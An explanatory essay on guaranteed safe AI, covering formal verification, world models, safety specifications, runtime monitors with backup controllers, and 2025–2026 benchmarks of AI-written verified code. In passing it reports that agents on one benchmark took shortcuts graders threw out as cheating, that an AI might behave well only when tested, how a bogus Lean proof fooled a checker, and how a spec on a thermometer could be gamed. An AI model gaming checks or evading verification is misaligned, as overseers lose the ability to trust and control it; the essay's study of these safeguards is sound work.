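# Provably safe AI and the assumption that its builders are responsible

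## Background: proofs about software and the people who build AI

Several research programmes aim to make powerful AI provably safe, with a mathematical guarantee instead of testing alone. The guarantee is a theorem that, given a description of an AI system and its surroundings, the system will not cause certain harms, or will cause them with at most a stated probability. The technique comes from formal verification, which uses machine-checkable mathematics to prove that a system, as modelled, meets a written requirement. Engineers already use it on chip designs and some critical software. Researchers disagree about how far it can be applied to AI. They also disagree about how responsible the people who build AI are, which matters because a guarantee helps only where a builder chooses to provide one.

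### A small program and its proof

Take a program that returns the absolute value of a whole number, an example from the lecture notes *Verifying programs with Dafny*. Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. The programmer writes the requirement next to the code, and the tool tries to prove that the code meets it. One way to write the program is this:

```
method Abs(x: int) returns (y: int)
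  ensures y >= 0
  ensures y == x || y == -x
{
  if x < 0 { y := -x; } else { y := x; }
}
```

The two lines that begin with `ensures` are the requirement: the result is never negative, and it equals either the input or the input with its sign flipped.

The proof has two cases. If x is below zero, the program returns −x, which is above zero and is one of the two values the second line allows. If x is zero or more, the program returns x, which is not negative and is the other allowed value. Every whole number falls under one of these cases, so the requirement holds for all of them. Testing the program on 3, −3 and 0 would show only that it gives the right answers for those three inputs.

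However, the proof shows only that the program meets the stated requirement, which may be wrong or incomplete. Without the second `ensures` line, a program that returns 0 for every input would pass. The official Dafny guide describes a proof that the code matches its annotations, "assuming they are correct, of course!"

OpenJDK's *add Math.absExact* explains that Java's standard absolute-value function returns a negative number for the most negative integer. A 32-bit integer runs from −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, so the lowest value has no positive counterpart and the function returns it unchanged. This is the only bad input among roughly 4.3 billion, so a tester who tried a million inputs at random would have about one chance in 4,300 of hitting it.

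A patient tester could run all 4.3 billion inputs, but this quickly becomes impractical as programs grow. In *Notes on Structured Programming* (1970), the Dutch computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra considered a circuit that multiplied two 27-bit integers. It had 2^54 possible inputs, and at some tens of microseconds each, trying them all would have taken more than 10,000 years. Dijkstra concluded that testing can reveal bugs but can never establish that there are none. Testers who treat the mechanism as a black box can only sample its behavior, so a convincing argument for correctness has to look at its internal structure. He also noted that if each of N components is correct with probability p, the whole is correct with a probability of about p^N. A program with a thousand components, each 99% likely to be correct, therefore has about a 1 in 23,000 chance of being correct.

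The proof does not carry over to Java. It relied on the step "if x is below zero, then −x is above zero", which is true of whole numbers in mathematics but false for one value of Java's integers. Dafny's `int` is a mathematical integer, so the theorem stands, but it describes an idealised machine. Dijkstra advised stating explicitly which properties of the machine's arithmetic the proof needs. If the model used 32-bit arithmetic, the verifier would reject the program until the programmer excluded or handled that value.

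### Finding a proof and checking one

A formal proof is a string of symbols, and proofs can be very hard to find because the number of possible strings grows exponentially with their length. In *Provably safe systems*, a manifesto for provably safe AI, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) show how much it helps to break a proof in two. On a simple count, searching separately for two halves of length n takes 2^n + 2^n steps, while searching for the whole proof at once takes 2^(2n). For n = 20, that is about two million steps instead of about a trillion.

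A checker goes through a proof line by line and confirms that each line is an axiom or follows from earlier lines by one of a fixed set of rules. It does no searching. Tegmark and Omohundro cite a checker for Metamath, a formal language for mathematics, that is 300 lines of Python and runs in time proportional to the proof's length.

Fermat's Last Theorem shows how much longer it can take to find a proof than to check one. Mathematicians looked for a proof for over 350 years. Andrew Wiles presented one in 1993, but a reviewer's question exposed a hole in it, and the repaired version, 129 pages long, appeared in 1995. *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem*, by the AI company Anthropic, reports that in August 2026 dozens of agents running its model Claude took 11 days to rewrite the argument in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. The result was 13 million lines long. Checking it with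 a clean build took 5 hours 52 minutes on 96 processor cores, according to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*. A second, independently written checker also accepted it. Humans wrote none of the mathematics beyond the one-line statement of the theorem.

People therefore have to trust only the checker and the one line, not the agents that wrote those 13 million lines, but checkers can have bugs. In September 2026 the security firm Trail of Bits published *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin*, which contains a bogus proof, short enough for a screenshot, that Lean marked as correct. The proof used a function that extracts part of a text. For an extremely distant position in the text, Lean's logical definition of the function gave an empty text, while the compiled version gave back the whole text. These two results contradict each other, and any statement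 can be proved from a contradiction.

The bug was outside Lean's kernel, the small core that checks each step. The bogus proof used an option that requires trusting the compiler as well, and Lean's printout of the proof's axioms showed this. Anthropic's proof uses only Lean's three standard axioms, so the bug does not affect it. Still, the episode is a warning that easy checking is useful only if the trusted part is small and sound, and if someone looks at what a given proof has added to it.

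Tegmark and Omohundro base their case on the fact that proofs are harder to find than to check. An untrusted AI system can search for a program and a proof of its safety, as long as the system has no influence over the checker. A more intelligent system may find proofs faster, but it cannot make a sound checker accept a proof of a false statement.

### Why testing worries AI researchers

A modern AI model is far harder to test exhaustively than Dijkstra's multiplier. Its inputs are texts, images and events of almost unlimited variety, and its behaviour comes from training, so developers have no design document that specifies it. They therefore test a sample of inputs by running evaluations and hiring red teams, people who try to provoke dangerous behaviour. In *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024) grant that this finds real failures, which developers can then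 fix, but object that a test that finds none puts no limit on the failures that could remain. They note that OpenAI spent months evaluating ChatGPT, and users found ways around its safeguards within a day of its release.

Testing can support an estimate of a system's failure rate, under assumptions. If a self-driving car covers a million miles without a test driver stepping in, Dalrymple and colleagues say, its failure rate is probably below one per million miles in the same conditions. Even that is a weak inference, because a car that failed once per million miles on average would still complete a million miles without a failure about 37% of the time. Conditions can also change, since human drivers may become more aggressive around such cars once they are used to them. A proof based on the assumption that drivers are polite would fail in the same way, but the assumption would be written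 down where someone could dispute it. An AI system might also recognise that it is being tested and behave well only during the test.

A bug's rarity is no protection against an adversary. A random test has a one in 4.3 billion chance of hitting Java's bad integer, but an attacker who knows about it can use it every time. Dalrymple and colleagues add that someone could plant a backdoor (a hidden trigger for bad behaviour) in a model, and that it could be cryptographically hard to detect without knowing the trigger.

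Tegmark and Omohundro go further and hold that provable safety is the only path to controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. They appeal to Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in all models of a set of axioms has a proof. If a safety property has no proof, they reason, some way to violate it exists, and a powerful enough adversary may well find it. The logic is sound for a system that the axioms describe fully. But failing to find a proof doesn't show that none exists, and a safe system could go indefinitely without anyone finding its proof. The argument does support a preference for systems designed from the start to make a proof feasible to find.

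### Loss of control, misuse and the builder

Suppose a dangerous virus escapes from a laboratory where an AI system ran the equipment. If the staff wanted a vaccine and the system pursued something else against their wishes, this is loss of control. It is misuse if a customer wanted the virus and the system did exactly what the customer told it to do. The trouble may also have begun earlier, with whoever built the system. A bad actor (a person, group or state that builds or uses powerful AI to do serious harm) may have left out every safeguard on purpose, or a careless builder may have meant no harm but never checked that the system was safe.

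A guarantee protects directly against loss of control, because it constrains the system whatever the system's aims turn out to be. It can also block misuse. Tegmark and Omohundro argue that no malicious user can get a system behind a developer's interface to do something it provably cannot do. But when the threat is the builder, the guarantee may never have existed, and the virus would still get out even if the mathematics were flawless.

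Misuse is hard to separate from building when a model is open-weight, meaning its developer has published the trained parameters and anyone with suitable hardware can run or alter it. A user who removes the safeguards has in effect become a builder. Tegmark and Omohundro mention a language model from Meta whose parameters leaked within a week of the company giving academics access, and an anonymous hacker who turned another open model into "Chaos-GPT", with the goal of destroying humanity. Chaos-GPT is evidence that someone will try such a thing, if only as a prank, but it is little evidence of what such a person could achieve.

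### From program proofs to guaranteed safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro trace proofs about programs to Alan Turing in 1936, and date formal methods as a field to the 1980s. By 2000, chip designers routinely used automatic provers, but full proofs of large software remained rare and laborious. The usual example is seL4, an operating-system kernel whose developers proved its properties with what Tegmark and Omohundro call "gargantuan effort".

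Steve Omohundro, an American computer scientist, was among the first to propose the method for advanced AI. His slides *Design Principles for Safe AGI* (Self-Aware Systems, 2011) list properties that a designer might prove of an early system, such as that it uses only specified resources or reliably shuts down under specified conditions. *Autonomous Technology and the Greater Human Good* (Omohundro, 2013) developed this into a plan for "provably safe but limited" systems. People would use these to design and verify more capable successors, much as masons support a stone arch with a wooden frame until it can stand alone.

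Omohundro also considered the builder. In *The Safe-AI Scaffolding Strategy is a positive way forward* (2013), an excerpt from the same paper, he sorted harmful systems into seven kinds, from "sloppy" ones, which were meant to be safe but designed badly, to ones that gain from thwarting others. He warned that once designs for powerful systems circulate widely, a simple change to a system's goals would be enough to make it harmful. The harmful system would also have an advantage, because it would lack the limits that make the others safe. He wanted society to prevent such systems or catch them early, as with forest fires, and he accepted that this pointed towards pervasive surveillance.

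Others used the word "provably" for different purposes. *Safety engineering for artificial general intelligence* (Yampolskiy and Fox, 2014) called for systems with human-friendly values that they provably keep even while improving themselves. The title of a 2017 talk by Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, *Provably Beneficial AI*, became a slogan. Russell has in mind theorems about a machine that is uncertain what people want and learns it from their behaviour. One result is that, under certain assumptions, such a machine has no incentive to resist being switched off. This is a proof about a type of design, not about a particular piece of code. In a later chapter, *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Russell called enforcement "more problematic, given our lack of success in containing malware".

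By 2023 AI had begun to find formal proofs, and Tegmark and Omohundro expected it soon to take over the labour that had kept verification rare. They also proposed that powerful hardware should run only software that carries a proof of its own safety. A year later both men joined Dalrymple, Russell and thirteen others in writing *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*. That paper gave this family of approaches its name and its common structure of a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. Dalrymple and colleagues leave politics mostly to others, but they concede that solving the technical problems is "not sufficient if the solutions are not globally implemented".

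If some builders of powerful AI never seek a mathematical guarantee of safety, or seek one that protects only themselves, how much safety do these guarantees offer everyone else? How far can hardware that enforces proofs, better protection of likely targets, and law reduce the remaining danger?

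## Guaranteed safe AI: a world model, a safety specification and a verifier

The requirement on the absolute-value program mentioned only the program's input and output, so its proof needed no facts about anything outside the computer. Most requirements on AI systems do depend on such facts. For example, a proof that a controller will never overheat a battery must start from some description of how batteries heat up. Dalrymple and colleagues therefore divide the job among three components. The world model is a mathematical description of how the AI system's outputs affect its surroundings. The safety specification states precisely which behaviours or outcomes are acceptable, in terms that the world model can express. The verifier checks the system, or one of its outputs, against the specification, relative to the world model.

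Their Definition 3.1 reserves the name "guaranteed safe" for AI systems that get a quantitative safety guarantee from these components, under three criteria:

1. The specification encodes how much risk society will accept, ideally after collective deliberation.
2. The verifier gives a quantitative guarantee that the AI system satisfies the specification with respect to the world model. This can be a proof, a bound on a probability, a guarantee that holds only in the limit, or something comparable.
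3. The world model covers all future effects of the system and its environment that bear on the specification. Where feasible it over-approximates them, meaning that it includes everything that could happen and perhaps some things that could not.

Designers who are unsure which world model or specification is right may use several at once, or a probability distribution over them. The requirement for collective deliberation fits oddly with the rest of the definition, because the mathematics works equally well if the system's owner alone chooses the specification.

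### A battery and its controller

Suppose an AI system decides how hard a battery works. At each step it picks a setting u, which is −1 (cool), 0 (idle), 1 (work) or 2 (work hard). The battery must stay at or below 60 degrees. Engineers have found that each step changes the temperature by 5u degrees, plus between 0 and 2 degrees of extra heat that they cannot predict. If T is the temperature now, d the extra heat and T′ the temperature after the step, then

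T′ = T + 5u + d, where 0 ≤ d ≤ 2.

This equation is the world model. The specification is that T never exceeds 60, and the verifier is a line of arithmetic. With the battery at 50 degrees, it gives these results:

| Proposed setting | Temperature after the step | Result |
|---|---|---|
| u = −1 | 45 to 47 | passes |
| u = 0 | 50 to 52 | passes |
| u = 1 | 55 to 57 | passes |
| u = 2 | 60 to 62 | refused |

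The rejected setting might have been harmless, because the battery would have stopped at exactly 60 with no extra heat. The verifier still rejects the setting because it checks the worst case.

In operation, the AI system reads the temperature and proposes a setting. The verifier uses the world model to work out every possible outcome and compares the hottest with the limit. Only a setting that passes goes to the battery. If it fails, either the AI system proposes another or a simpler backup controller takes over. Afterwards, a monitor compares the new temperature with the prediction. A reading of 58 degrees after u = 1 at 50 degrees would mean that the world model is wrong and the guarantee no longer holds. Dalrymple and colleagues want the surrounding infrastructure to detect such mismatches and disable the AI system when they appear.

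Verification does not depend on how the AI system arrived at its proposal, so the system could be a neural network that nobody understands. Earlier proposals for "boxing" a powerful AI tried to make it harmless by restricting its channels to the outside world, such as letting it answer questions only in text. With guaranteed safe AI, the channels can stay open because the verifier controls what passes through them.

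Checking each proposal as it comes is called runtime verification. In static verification, designers instead prove once, before deployment, that a controller would choose an acceptable setting at every possible temperature. *Safeguarded AI* (Dalrymple, 2024), the plan for a research programme at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), points out that runtime verification has an advantage where the number of cases to check in advance grows exponentially. A runtime verifier checks only the situations that arise, though it has to be fast enough to keep up.

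An appendix to the 2024 paper defines the framework formally. A policy π takes the history of observations and actions and returns a probability distribution over the next action. A world model m takes a state and an action and returns a *set* of probability distributions over what happens next. A specification ψ assigns each pair of policy and world model a number between 0 and 1, and the verifier V computes or estimates that number. A guaranteed safe AI system is the bundle ⟨π, m, ψ, V⟩, provided that V(π, m) falls in a permissible range. For the battery, ψ could be the lowest probability of staying at or below 60 degrees under anything the world model permits, and the only permissible value would be 1. Because "guaranteed safe" describes the bundle, the same neural network used with a different battery would need a new world model and a new check.

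### World models that may be vague but not wrong

The range of 0 to 2 degrees is an over-approximation. Perhaps the real battery only ever adds between 0.3 and 1.1 degrees. The model is then imprecise, but it includes everything the battery really does, so a proof that covers every case in the model also covers the real battery. If the real battery sometimes adds 2.5 degrees, the model is wrong and the proof does not cover those steps.

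A vaguer world model reduces performance. If the model allows for up to 2 degrees of extra heat, the verifier accepts u = 1 at any temperature up to 53. If the engineers are less confident and widen the range to 5 degrees, it accepts u = 1 only up to 50. Beyond 5 degrees they can't guarantee anything in the long run, because the battery might get hotter with every step even at the cooling setting.

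The extra heat is also an example of what computer scientists call nondeterminism, where a model lists the possible outcomes without assigning them probabilities. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest modelling people this way. They note that an accurate and interpretable model of human behaviour would itself be an artificial general intelligence, so a plan that needed one would be circular. Suppose the extra heat comes from a driver who may turn on the car's heating at any moment. The model has to allow for every pattern of switching, but need not predict which one will occur, and the verifier has to confirm that all of them end safely.

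This works well for a driver with one switch. A self-driving car that allowed for every movement a pedestrian could physically make could hardly drive down a street. Its designers would have to rule out some movements, and each one they ruled out would become an assumption of the proof.

Dalrymple and colleagues rank world models from level 0, where there is none, to level 5, by how much safety they would give if they worked. At level 1, the world model is a black-box simulator trained on data. Its predictions may be excellent, but nobody can say where they will fail. A level 4 model comes with a proof that it is a sound abstraction of the laws of physics, meaning that it allows everything the physics allows. Level 5 uses no world model because the specification has to hold in every possible world. The proof about the absolute-value program comes close to this level. A single system can mix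 levels, with strict models of its sensors and looser ones of the people around it.

Physics alone would not be enough to build a world model. Whether a molecule is poisonous, for example, depends on facts about human cells that must be measured because nobody can deduce them from fundamental laws. Researchers disagree about whether adequate models of complicated environments can be built. One hope is to learn them from data and track the error. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes agents that refine a predictive model as they act and build from it a symbolic abstraction that a verifier can analyse.

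If designers can quantify the chance that their model is wrong, they can include it in the guarantee. Suppose the model fails with probability at most ε at each step, and the verifier has proved the system safe for n steps relative to the model. Dalrymple and colleagues conclude that the system will be safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)^n. A controller that acts once a second takes about 31.5 million steps a year. For a full year, the formula gives about 97% if ε is one in a billion, but practically zero if ε is one in a million. For a single hour, an ε of one in a million gives 99.6%.

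This is an argument for short deployments. The paper suggests approving a system for a limited period, after which it shuts down or switches to a safe mode unless it passes verification again. Verification is also easier because it only has to cover that period.

### Writing the specification

The 60-degree limit is at level 3 on the paper's scale of specifications, which runs from 0 to 7. A level 3 specification is a limited property, written by hand, that is fairly easy to express formally. At level 2 the specification is in ordinary language and a black-box AI system interprets it, so the guarantee depends on an interpretation that nobody can inspect. A level 7 specification would encode everything that people might want in every context, and it is hard to imagine anyone finishing one.

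Many useful specifications resemble the battery's. Dalrymple and colleagues mention DNA synthesisers that provably cannot make certain pathogens, and machines that nobody can log in to without the right credentials. Specifying the whole system instead of its parts can also help. For example, engineers can define what it means for a car not to hit a pedestrian, even though nobody has a formal definition of correctly recognising one in a camera image.

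Harm in general is much harder to specify. The paper's appendix offers a starting point based on causal models, which are diagrams of variables with equations for how each depends on the others. An event causes harm if it leads to an outcome worse than some default and an alternative event would have led to a better one. Suppose a medical AI gives a patient the weaker of two drugs, and the patient partly recovers. The AI did no harm if the default is no treatment, because the patient is better off than that, but it did harm if the default is the usual standard of care. Whoever writes the specification has to choose the default, and the paper says that applying the definition in a complex world model would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge".

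A safety specification also differs from the reward that developers use to train many AI systems, because a system trained on reward may always gain more by raising its score. To reduce this incentive, Dalrymple and colleagues require that a system be able to satisfy a specification completely. A battery at 55 degrees meets the limit, and cooling it to 20 earns no extra credit.

A badly chosen limit is still dangerous, though. Suppose the engineers wrote the specification to limit the thermometer's reading, which normally matches the battery's temperature, instead of the temperature itself. An AI system that found a way to chill the thermometer could then run the battery at any temperature and still satisfy the specification. To prevent this, the engineers would have to limit the battery's actual temperature in the specification and include the thermometer, with all the ways its reading can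 be wrong, in the world model.

### Proofs, bounds and limits

A scale from 0 to 10 ranks verifiers, and its lower half consists of various kinds of testing. At level 2, for instance, developers run a standard set of tests that lets outsiders compare systems. At level 6, the verifier uses a procedure that would cover every possible input if it ran forever. At level 9, it produces a sound upper bound on the probability of failure, meaning the true probability is never higher than the bound. A proof that failure is impossible also belongs at level 9, as a bound of zero.

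Dalrymple and colleagues say that strong guarantees need a verifier at level 8, 9 or 10. At level 8, users can already find out how much of the space of possibilities remains unchecked after a finite time, and level 10 is level 9 with a proof short enough for humans to follow. But Definition 3.1 also allows guarantees that hold only in the limit, and Dalrymple's plan for ARIA counts level 7, which is level 6 plus a targeted search for failures, as a guaranteed safe method. A claim that a system is "guaranteed safe" could therefore mean several different things.

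The battery check in the table gives a yes-or-no proof, but a proof can also bound a probability. Suppose the engineers also establish that the extra heat exceeds 1 degree on at most one step in a thousand, whatever the conditions. At 49 degrees, u = 2 takes the battery to 59 plus the extra heat, so it can pass 60 only when the extra heat exceeds 1 degree. The probability of overheating is therefore at most 0.1%. That bound is enough to approve the setting under a specification that tolerates a 1% risk, but not under one that tolerates only 0.01%.

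Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2024), in *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?*, look for such bounds for an AI system that doesn't know which theory of the world is true. They compare the system to a committee whose members each hold a theory, where one member is right but nobody knows which. If only that member foresees that an action will do harm, averaging the committee's predictions can hide the warning. If the committee always follows the most alarming prediction, it will never underestimate the danger, but it may never act. Bengio and colleagues therefore weight each theory by its posterior probability, which reflects how plausible the theory was at the start and how well it has predicted the data since.

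One of their results holds only after enough data. The system looks for the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted risk of harm. If the observations are independent samples from a fixed source, there is some number N such that, after N observations, the risk under that theory is at least as high as the true risk. The theorem doesn't give the value of N, so an operator can't tell from it whether the bound is valid yet.

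Another bound holds from the first observation, even if the source of the data changes. The operator chooses δ, the acceptable probability that the bound fails. The system ranks the theories by posterior probability and keeps each theory whose probability is at least a fraction α of the total for that theory and all those ranked above it. If α is smaller than δ times the initial probability of the true theory, then with probability at least 1 − δ, the true theory is always kept and the highest risk predicted by any kept theory is never below the true risk.

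The condition on α is demanding. Bengio and colleagues tried the method on a simulated ten-armed slot machine that exploded if a payout was too high. The payouts depended on ten hidden bits, so there were 1,024 possible theories, all equally probable at the start. To limit the chance of failure to 5%, α would have to be below about 0.00005, so the guardrail would have to consider even very implausible theories. Over 10,000 episodes, a guardrail with α close to zero rejected almost every action, so there were few explosions but earnings were low. With α close to 1, it rarely rejected an action, and the machine often exploded. Bengio and colleagues list excessive caution first among the open problems.

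Both theorems also assume that the true theory is on the list and has a probability above zero. As with the battery, a cautious calculation protects only against possibilities that somebody included.

### Keeping a way back

In May 2016 a student pilot lost consciousness above the Arizona desert while turning an F-16 at nearly nine times the force of gravity. The aircraft dived from more than 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under ten seconds. An automatic system then detected that the aircraft was about to crash, rolled the wings level and pulled up less than 3,000 feet above the ground. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) uses the incident to introduce a general method. An unverified primary controller, here the pilot, flies the aircraft. A monitor checks whether the aircraft is still safe, and a simple backup controller takes over when necessary.

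This design is attractive for AI because the difficulty of verification depends on the monitor and the backup. Hobbs and colleagues point out that verification does not get harder when the primary controller becomes more complex, and that engineers need not repeat it when they change that controller.

The battery's cooling setting can serve as a backup. At u = −1, cooling removes 5 degrees per step and at most 2 are added, so the temperature drops by at least 3 degrees at every step. From any temperature up to 60 degrees, the backup can keep the battery within its limit for as long as it runs. The verifier only needs to check whether a proposed setting could take the battery above 60 degrees on the next step. If it couldn't, the backup will still be available afterwards, whatever the AI system proposes next, so checking one step ahead is enough for a guarantee with no time limit.

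Suppose the battery is at 50 degrees and the extra heat is always at its maximum. The AI system proposes u = 1, the verifier approves it, and the battery reaches 57. A second u = 1 would take it to 64, so the verifier rejects it. The verifier approves idling, which takes the battery to 59. Idling again would take it to 61, so the backup cools it to 56 instead. Without a backup, the verifier would have to approve a whole plan in advance. It would reject even a plan to idle for ten steps from 50 degrees, because the battery could reach 70.

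In this example the backup can rescue the battery from every temperature that the specification allows, but usually a backup can't rescue a system from every allowed state. Hobbs and colleagues describe a car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles per hour. Its state is allowed because it hasn't hit anything yet, but it isn't recoverable because no brakes could stop the car in time. A sound verifier has to keep the system within the recoverable states.

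The battery behaves like the car if its cooling takes one step to start and the battery idles in the meantime. From 60 degrees it could then reach 62 before the cooling began, so only temperatures up to 58 are recoverable. At 52 degrees the verifier has to reject u = 1, because the battery could end the step as high as 59, which is within the limit, but the backup might then act too late.

There may be no simple formula for an aircraft's recoverable states. Instead, the monitor can simulate what would happen if the backup took over now, and check that the aircraft would reach a state engineers already know to be safe, such as circling at a constant height. The monitor does not need to simulate the primary controller.

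Control engineers call one version of this method the Simplex architecture, and *Synergistic Simplex* (2026) still builds on it for autonomous vehicles. According to *Restart-Based Fault-Tolerance* (2017), any unverified controller may run while the system is in a recoverable state, but only if the backup and the component that decides when to switch to it both work correctly in every cycle. If they share a processor with the AI system, the proof no longer applies after a crash.

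The method also needs a backup. Dalrymple and colleagues note that switching off the controller of a moving car would be dangerous, so the backup has to bring the car to a safe state first. Some actions leave no safe state to return to. If an AI system publishes the recipe for a poison, no later action can make people forget it. The verifier then has to check the publication itself, which requires a world model that covers what readers might do.

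ARIA's programme, which calls its verifier a "gatekeeper", also adopted the backup. Dalrymple's plan pairs a high-performance controller with a backup that performs the task less well but is safe in a wider range of situations. In November 2025 the programme dropped a plan to develop specialised AI for the work because ordinary frontier models had improved faster than expected (ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot*, 2025). Ammann's revised plan for the programme, *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), instead put the £18 million into tools for formal modelling and proof, with cybersecurity as the first application. The programme's later aims still include systems that combine a main controller, a monitor and a backup under one guarantee.

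### What the guarantee does not cover

The battery's verifier treats the AI system as something that might do anything within a stated range, much as the world model treats the driver. *Containment Verification* (Moon and Varshney, 2026) applies the same idea to software agents. Language models usually act through a framework, a layer of ordinary software that turns their output into actions such as deleting a file or sending a payment. Moon and Varshney modelled the AI in Dafny as a procedure with no content, which could return any action on the framework's list. They then proved that a small framework called PocketFlow produces only effects that comply with a written policy, whatever sequence of actions the AI chooses.

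The proof holds for any model, however capable or hostile, but only for effects that pass through the framework. Moon and Varshney state this as an assumption, and they leave bugs in the operating system, the hardware or the software that runs the framework to other defences. The proof also doesn't cover whether what the AI writes is true, so an agent that is allowed to send email can send a lie unless the policy restricts something about the message that the framework can check.

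A guarantee can also cover only part of an AI system. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), which lists guaranteed safety by design among its research areas, presents this as useful because it leaves humans with less to control. But someone who hears that a product contains verified components should ask which ones.

Another problem is the systems for which nobody has sought a guarantee. ARIA's programme originally aimed to build a consensus that powerful AI should operate only behind gatekeepers. In the revision, Ammann judges that such a consensus is now less likely to come in time, and turns to making society more resilient instead.

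No improvement to the verifier would close this gap. Suppose one household runs the verified battery controller and its neighbour installs a charger with no verifier. The world model can treat the neighbour like the driver, as someone who may do anything within certain limits. The verifier could then establish that the first household's controller will keep its own battery at or below 60 degrees whatever the neighbour does, but the neighbour's battery could still catch fire and burn down both houses.

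## How far safety guarantees can be obtained in practice

A builder who wants a guarantee needs a world model, a specification and a proof. AI systems have become very good at finding proofs. There is much less evidence that AI systems or people can write a trustworthy model of a virus or a city street, and most of the dispute about feasibility is over whether they can.

### Code that comes with a proof

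In a short talk, *Provably Safe AI*, Tegmark (2025) proposed that developers stop deploying their most powerful neural networks and instead use them to discover new algorithms and write those algorithms as ordinary software, with a proof that the software meets a human's specification. He calls this vericoding. In vibe coding, by contrast, someone describes a program in plain English and an AI system writes code that may have bugs. Tegmark gave success rates for vericoding of 82% in Dafny, 44% in Rust (a general-purpose programming language) and 27% in Lean.

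The plan requires networks that can turn what they know into code. Tegmark conjectures that more intelligent networks can export a larger share of their knowledge this way. His only support is an analogy to cats, which can't code, and people, who can code a modest fraction of what they know. If a network's most valuable skills can't be turned into code, someone will still want to deploy the network itself.

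The three success rates come from *A benchmark for vericoding* (Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues, 2025), which Tegmark helped to write. The team collected 12,504 specifications and tested nine off-the-shelf models on those that passed its quality checks. One task is to write a function that adds two numbers, each given as a list of binary digits. The specification requires that, if both inputs contain only 0s and 1s, the output does too and its value equals their sum. The model must supply both the program and a proof that it meets the specification. If the proof checker rejects them, the model sees the error messages and can try again, with up to five attempts in all on most tasks.

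Tegmark's figures count a task as solved if any of the nine models solved it. A builder with a single model would have done worse:

| Language | Solved by at least one model | Solved by the best single model |
|---|---|---|
| Dafny | 82% | 67.5% (Claude Opus 4.1) |
| Rust, with the verifier Verus | 44% | 30.9% (GPT-5) |
| Lean | 27% | 17.9% (GPT-5) |

The same goes for another of his figures, a rise from 68% to 96% in about a year on the easier task of proving existing Dafny programs correct. It compares one model's 68% with the pool's 96%. The best single model had reached 89%, which is still fast progress.

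Bursuc and colleagues also inspected a sample of the successes by hand. The specification was too weak in roughly 9% of them and translated the original task poorly in another 15%. The proofs were valid, but about a quarter of them proved something other than what the task's author intended. The absolute-value program has the same problem if the second line of its requirement is missing, because it could then return 0 for every input.

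### What changed in 2026

The Lean figure was soon out of date. In *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026), GPT-5.4 attempted 423 of the benchmark's Lean tasks. With nearly the original procedure, it solved 24.6%, only slightly more than GPT-5's 22.5% on the same tasks. When it could reason before answering, see its earlier attempts and search Lean's mathematical library, it solved 60.3% with ten model calls per task and 95.0% with fifty. Most of the improvement therefore came from letting the model work as a programmer would, and the 2025 score had understated what models could do.

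Dafny scores rose too. Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026) built *AxDafny*, a system that repairs its code and proofs using the errors the verifier reports. It verified 725 of 782 programs (92.7%) in an older benchmark. They also found that verification and ordinary tests measure different things, since a specification may omit something that a test catches, such as how long the program takes to run.

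These tasks are mostly single functions, but real software has many parts that depend on one another. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 43 whole code repositories, including blockchain protocols, distributed systems and data structures, with 2,705 specifications in total. A simple specification requires a new account in a ledger to start with a balance of zero. Agents had 90 minutes per repository to write the code and prove that it met every specification. The best agent, running GPT-5.5 at its highest reasoning setting, proved 87.3% of the specifications but completed only 27 of the 43 repositories.

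Ye and colleagues count a repository as solved only when every specification is proved. This is the right choice for safety, because a single unproved specification could leave a bug undetected. The agents often failed because they did not find an invariant, a property that stays true while a program runs and from which other properties follow. For the battery, "the temperature is at most 60 degrees, and the backup can keep it there" is an invariant. The agents tended to try to prove specifications one at a time when they needed to find a few invariants that many specifications shared.

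Some agents made the proof easier by replacing a complicated algorithm with a simpler, less efficient one that met the same specifications. In five such cases they proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 when they had to use the original code. This is legitimate, and Omohundro recommends designing systems so that a proof is feasible, but a verified system may then be slower than an unverified competitor. The graders threw out other shortcuts as cheating, including about 14% of the best agent's attempts on the specifications it failed to prove.

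A builder may have to verify a program that it can't rewrite. In *AutoSpec*, Li and Wang (2026) gave agents 159 existing Rust programs with human-written specifications and asked only for the proofs. In November 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 proved that 73.0% of the programs met their specifications, including half of the larger ones, which averaged 289 lines. The next best agent managed 18.9%, and Claude Opus 4.5, an older model, only 3.8%. The gap between the two Claude models suggests that the top score will soon be beaten.

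However, the AutoSpec proofs are about idealised programs. To make the proofs manageable, Li and Wang translate the computer's rounded decimal numbers into exact ones, and many of its fixed-size integers into integers that can grow without limit. Such a proof would miss the Java integer error. Li and Wang acknowledge this limitation, and their toolchain can keep exact machine arithmetic for some unsigned integers. A builder who wanted a guarantee for a real controller would need exact machine arithmetic throughout, which would make the proofs harder.

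### Two very long proofs

Until 2026 it was reasonable to think that a safety proof for a large system would be too long for anyone to write. Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem makes this harder to believe. Anthropic reports that the agents proved 29,500 intermediate theorems and wrote 13 million lines, more than five times the length of Lean's main community library. The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively. The agents succeeded after moving to a platform that kept a shared map of which theorems depended on which, so each agent could see what to prove next. The agents in *Vero* had run into a similar difficulty, as they could prove most things locally but often could not organise the whole.

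Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (October 2026) announced a still longer proof, of the classification of finite simple groups. Groups describe symmetry, and the finite simple groups are the building blocks of all finite groups. The human proof covers about 15,000 pages in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Staff at the company Axiom Math directed dozens of agents, which produced about 43.1 million lines of Lean in 24 days. In *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, Cureton, Ilin and colleagues report a problem in a published argument for the Unbalanced Group Theorem, which the classification relies on, and they proved the theorem another way.

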